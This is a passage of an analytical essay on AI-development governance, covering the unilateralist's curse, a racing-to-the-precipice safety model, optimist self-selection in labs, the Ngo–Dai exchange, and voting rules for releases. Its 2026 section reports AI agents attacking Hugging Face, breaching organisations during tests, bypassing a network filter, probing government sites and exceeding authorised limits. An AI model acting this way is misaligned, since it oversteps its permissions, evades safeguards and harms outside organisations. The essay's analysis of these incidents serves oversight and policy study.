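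The curse can also block a good plan that needs everyone to take part. If a pause in AI development has a true value of +1 but all ten developers have to join, there is an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. One optimist can therefore start a dangerous project or prevent a useful pause, and one pessimist with a veto can block something good.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the warning in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) concedes that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Its rule of deferring to others seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. It suggests several explanations. People may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, past societies may have been so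 hostile to new ideas that a little recklessness helped, or humanity may have been lucky.

The historical record is weaker evidence for AI than for astronomy, because we could only observe a history in which humanity survived every maverick's mistakes. The record can show that acting alone is usually worthwhile when the worst outcome is bearable, but it provides little evidence about steps that could end in extinction.

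### Why a race is dangerous even without optimists

Developers can take too much risk even when they all agree on how large the risk is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

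How far teams cut safety depends on their enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because a team that would have won anyway, with probability 1/n among n teams, now faces slightly more danger. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which happens at

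s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. The table shows the risk when μ = 1, including two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
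| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every row, and extra teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. This complicates the case for making companies more open. A company may build trust by publishing how it tests its models, but it could make the race worse if it also publishes exactly how far ahead it is.

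All the teams have the same accurate view of the danger, so a company full of pessimists would behave just as badly in the same position. Optimism can still increase the risk. If we extend the model so that both teams in the first row think cutting safety is only 80% as dangerous as it really is, they cut further, and the risk rises from 50% to 75% when no team's capability is known.

### How people sort themselves

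The unilateralist's curse is worse if the people able to take a dangerous step are unusually optimistic. Someone who expects careful development to succeed has a good reason to join an AI company. Someone who thinks only a halt can work has more reason to campaign for one than to join a company, and someone who thinks nothing can work may leave the field. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that such choices would distort even a vote limited to people able to carry out a project, because those who thought it too dangerous may never have developed that ability.

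When people move between organisations, the average survival estimate in both can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a laboratory has 70 optimists who put the chance of survival at 95% and 30 pessimists who put it at 50%. Each year, 10% of the optimists and 40% of the pessimists leave, and the laboratory replaces nobody. After two years it has 57 optimists and 11 pessimists, and its average estimate has risen from 82% to 88%. If the departing pessimists join a campaign whose members' average estimate is 20%, the campaign's average rises too.

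Optimists and pessimists are far from fully sorted into AI companies and outside campaigns. Many people, including some of Anthropic's founders, joined AI companies because they feared AI, and many company employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing the frontier. A worried employee can do things that outside campaigners can't, such as run a test before release.

There is little direct evidence that organisations turn gloomy people away. One applicant wasn't hired after a two-week work trial at a prominent effective altruist organisation, and later learned that the file on the trial included the remark "a bit of a downer". The manager had also complained about slow technical progress, so this doesn't show that the applicant was rejected for being gloomy, though the applicant's best guess was a clash of culture.

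The applicant's explanation is plausible, though. Ambitious projects attract people who assume they can overcome nearly any obstacle, and colleagues praise them for it. Such people may learn never to call a problem insurmountable. A reader agreed the pattern was real but doubted that "optimism" was the right word, since effective altruists are unusually pessimistic about some things. People who work on AI risk can be pessimistic about humanity's chances and still feel obliged to be optimistic about their own projects.

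Funding can sort people in the same way. The same applicant, who now edits AI safety research, thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was in the low to middle single digits, which could still justify spending a lot on prevention. But the applicant doubted that anyone could identify measures that would reliably reduce the risk, so chose to give to a malaria charity instead. When donors who reason this way give elsewhere, the remaining donors are more likely to believe that safety projects work, which makes it easier for weak projects to find support.

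Public departures show more clearly what insiders worry about. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to an NDTV report, he left before his shares had vested. Giving up money makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make him right. In October, KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that current and recently departed employees had testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk.

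A few departures can't show how many people leave because of fear. Most people who change jobs don't publicly explain why, and journalists are more interested in someone who leaves with a warning than in someone who leaves for a better salary. When an employee does leave with a warning, the public hears from someone who has seen the work up close, but the company loses a person who might have objected to the next risky step.

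### Did spreading alarm speed AI up?

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks it very plausible that LessWrong's thinking about AI risk has made things worse overall. In an exchange with Wei Dai, he argued that writers on the forum spread the idea that AI could decide humanity's future, and that this led extremely driven people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk to start their own AI projects. Ngo thinks these projects often did harm because their founders found it hard to trust others.

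Ngo sees the same thing among safety researchers. Some have encouraged people to expect conflict with China, and others have helped make AI more capable by working at Anthropic or developing tests of whether AI can improve itself. He also thinks governments can't respond well to AI risk unless they function well in general, which depends more on politics than philosophy. He described part of this as a strong claim that he had not yet fully defended.

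Dai agreed that the overall effect might have been negative, but blamed careless thinking and competition for status. He recalled that Yudkowsky and MIRI had planned for years to build the first AGI themselves and make it safe. Dai thinks this plan helped inspire today's AI companies, through the founding of DeepMind, and he had warned Yudkowsky at the time that it would probably backfire. He thinks more careful people could have foreseen much of the damage. He attributed Altman's and Musk's choices to a desire for power and a wish to be the hero.

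Ngo replied that if even LessWrong's leading figure hadn't been careful enough, Dai couldn't rely on careful thinking as the remedy. This is a good objection to Dai's solution, but whether the alarm did net harm depends on what would have happened without it. Companies might have built powerful AI a few years later for ordinary commercial reasons, with fewer people studying how to make it safe.

Ngo's argument is strongest on the narrower point that two people can believe the same warning and respond in opposite ways. One concludes that nobody should build AGI, and the other that a responsible person had better build it first. Anyone who spreads alarm should therefore consider who will hear it and what they can do about it. Dai has drawn a similar lesson and is reluctant to spread his ideas widely, in case people act on them too confidently.

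### What made companies pause in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work between July and September 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

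Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

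OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

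The incidents best explain the timing, since each pause in training followed one. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Six months later, events persuaded the company to pause some of its training anyway.

But an incident can't change a decision until somebody notices it. Anthropic's breaches began in April, but the company announced no pause over them until the summer. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on staff who had designed a test that the model could fail. Whether those staff were pessimists is unknown, and neither company has published the arguments for and against stopping. Managers may have learned from the July letter that many employees would support a delay, but no public evidence connects the letter to a particular pause.

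Outside pressure probably mattered too, although its effect is harder to isolate. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first, so OpenAI had little chance of handling it quietly. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI only in September, too late to have caused the August pauses. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies had begun earlier, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). President Trump was pushing the other way and had rejected calls for new guardrails by mid-September.

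So the companies stopped mainly after something had gone wrong in public or in their own systems. This supports Shah's expectation that people will respond to early failures, at least to those they notice and survive. The August pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. In September it promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but that leaves the judgement to OpenAI, which wants to resume.

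### What a funder or director can do

A director who wants the benefit of different opinions can set up separate teams. Two groups might test the same safety method without seeing each other's results, then compare findings on a date fixed in advance, since without a deadline they could go on disagreeing indefinitely. Kitcher also found that in a large field, one person who switches to an unpopular method may achieve nothing, because some methods need a minimum number of people before they make progress. A director with 20 researchers should therefore move five or six to such a method together rather than just one.

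Directors can also require dissent. Before discussing a major release, everyone involved could independently write down how risky they think it is. One team could be assigned to argue against the release, with access to the same models and tests. Someone who expects failure will probably search harder for problems than a colleague who is only assigned to argue that side, so the company needs to keep some real pessimists. It could reward the first person to find a serious flaw, as science rewards the first to make a discovery. It could also let people keep their shares if they resign over safety, so that nobody stays silent to keep them.

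Dissent alone won't stop the most optimistic developer from acting. Developers need a rule that binds them all for irreversible steps. The table applies four rules to ten developers with the same independent errors as before.

| Rule | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | 82% | almost 100% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
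| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 18% |

Even letting one arbitrary developer decide for everyone, such as the tallest (Bostrom and colleagues' example), would prevent most harmful releases. A majority vote does much better in both columns, though errors the developers share would make it less reliable than in the table. Requiring all ten to agree makes sense only if a wrong release would be far worse than a wrong refusal, as it would be if extinction were at stake.

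Their slogan for such rules is "comply in action, defy in thought". An optimist who loses the vote can still believe and argue that the release is safe, so the field keeps its variety of opinion. They give an example from biology. After two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse, though no law required it.

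Choosing the voters is the hard part. If only the leading AI companies vote, then people who thought AI too dangerous to build have no say, nor do the billions of others whom a mistake could kill. Letting powerful companies coordinate may also help them gain at everyone else's expense. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, while many members of the public might have voted for it. A rule for AI releases should therefore give votes to outsiders and leave employees free to report danger.

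The rule can also fail if a developer refuses to join. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Until governments make a similar accord binding, a company can at least announce which steps it won't take unless outside evaluators agree.

Funders are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If ten of them independently consider a project that would do more harm than good, one may well misjudge it and fund it. A funder who likes a risky proposal should find out who has already turned it down, and why. This matters a great deal when the project would make AI more capable or publish something that nobody can take back, but much less for a cheap experiment on a small model, where a lone enthusiast may be backing an idea that later proves right, as continental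 drift did.
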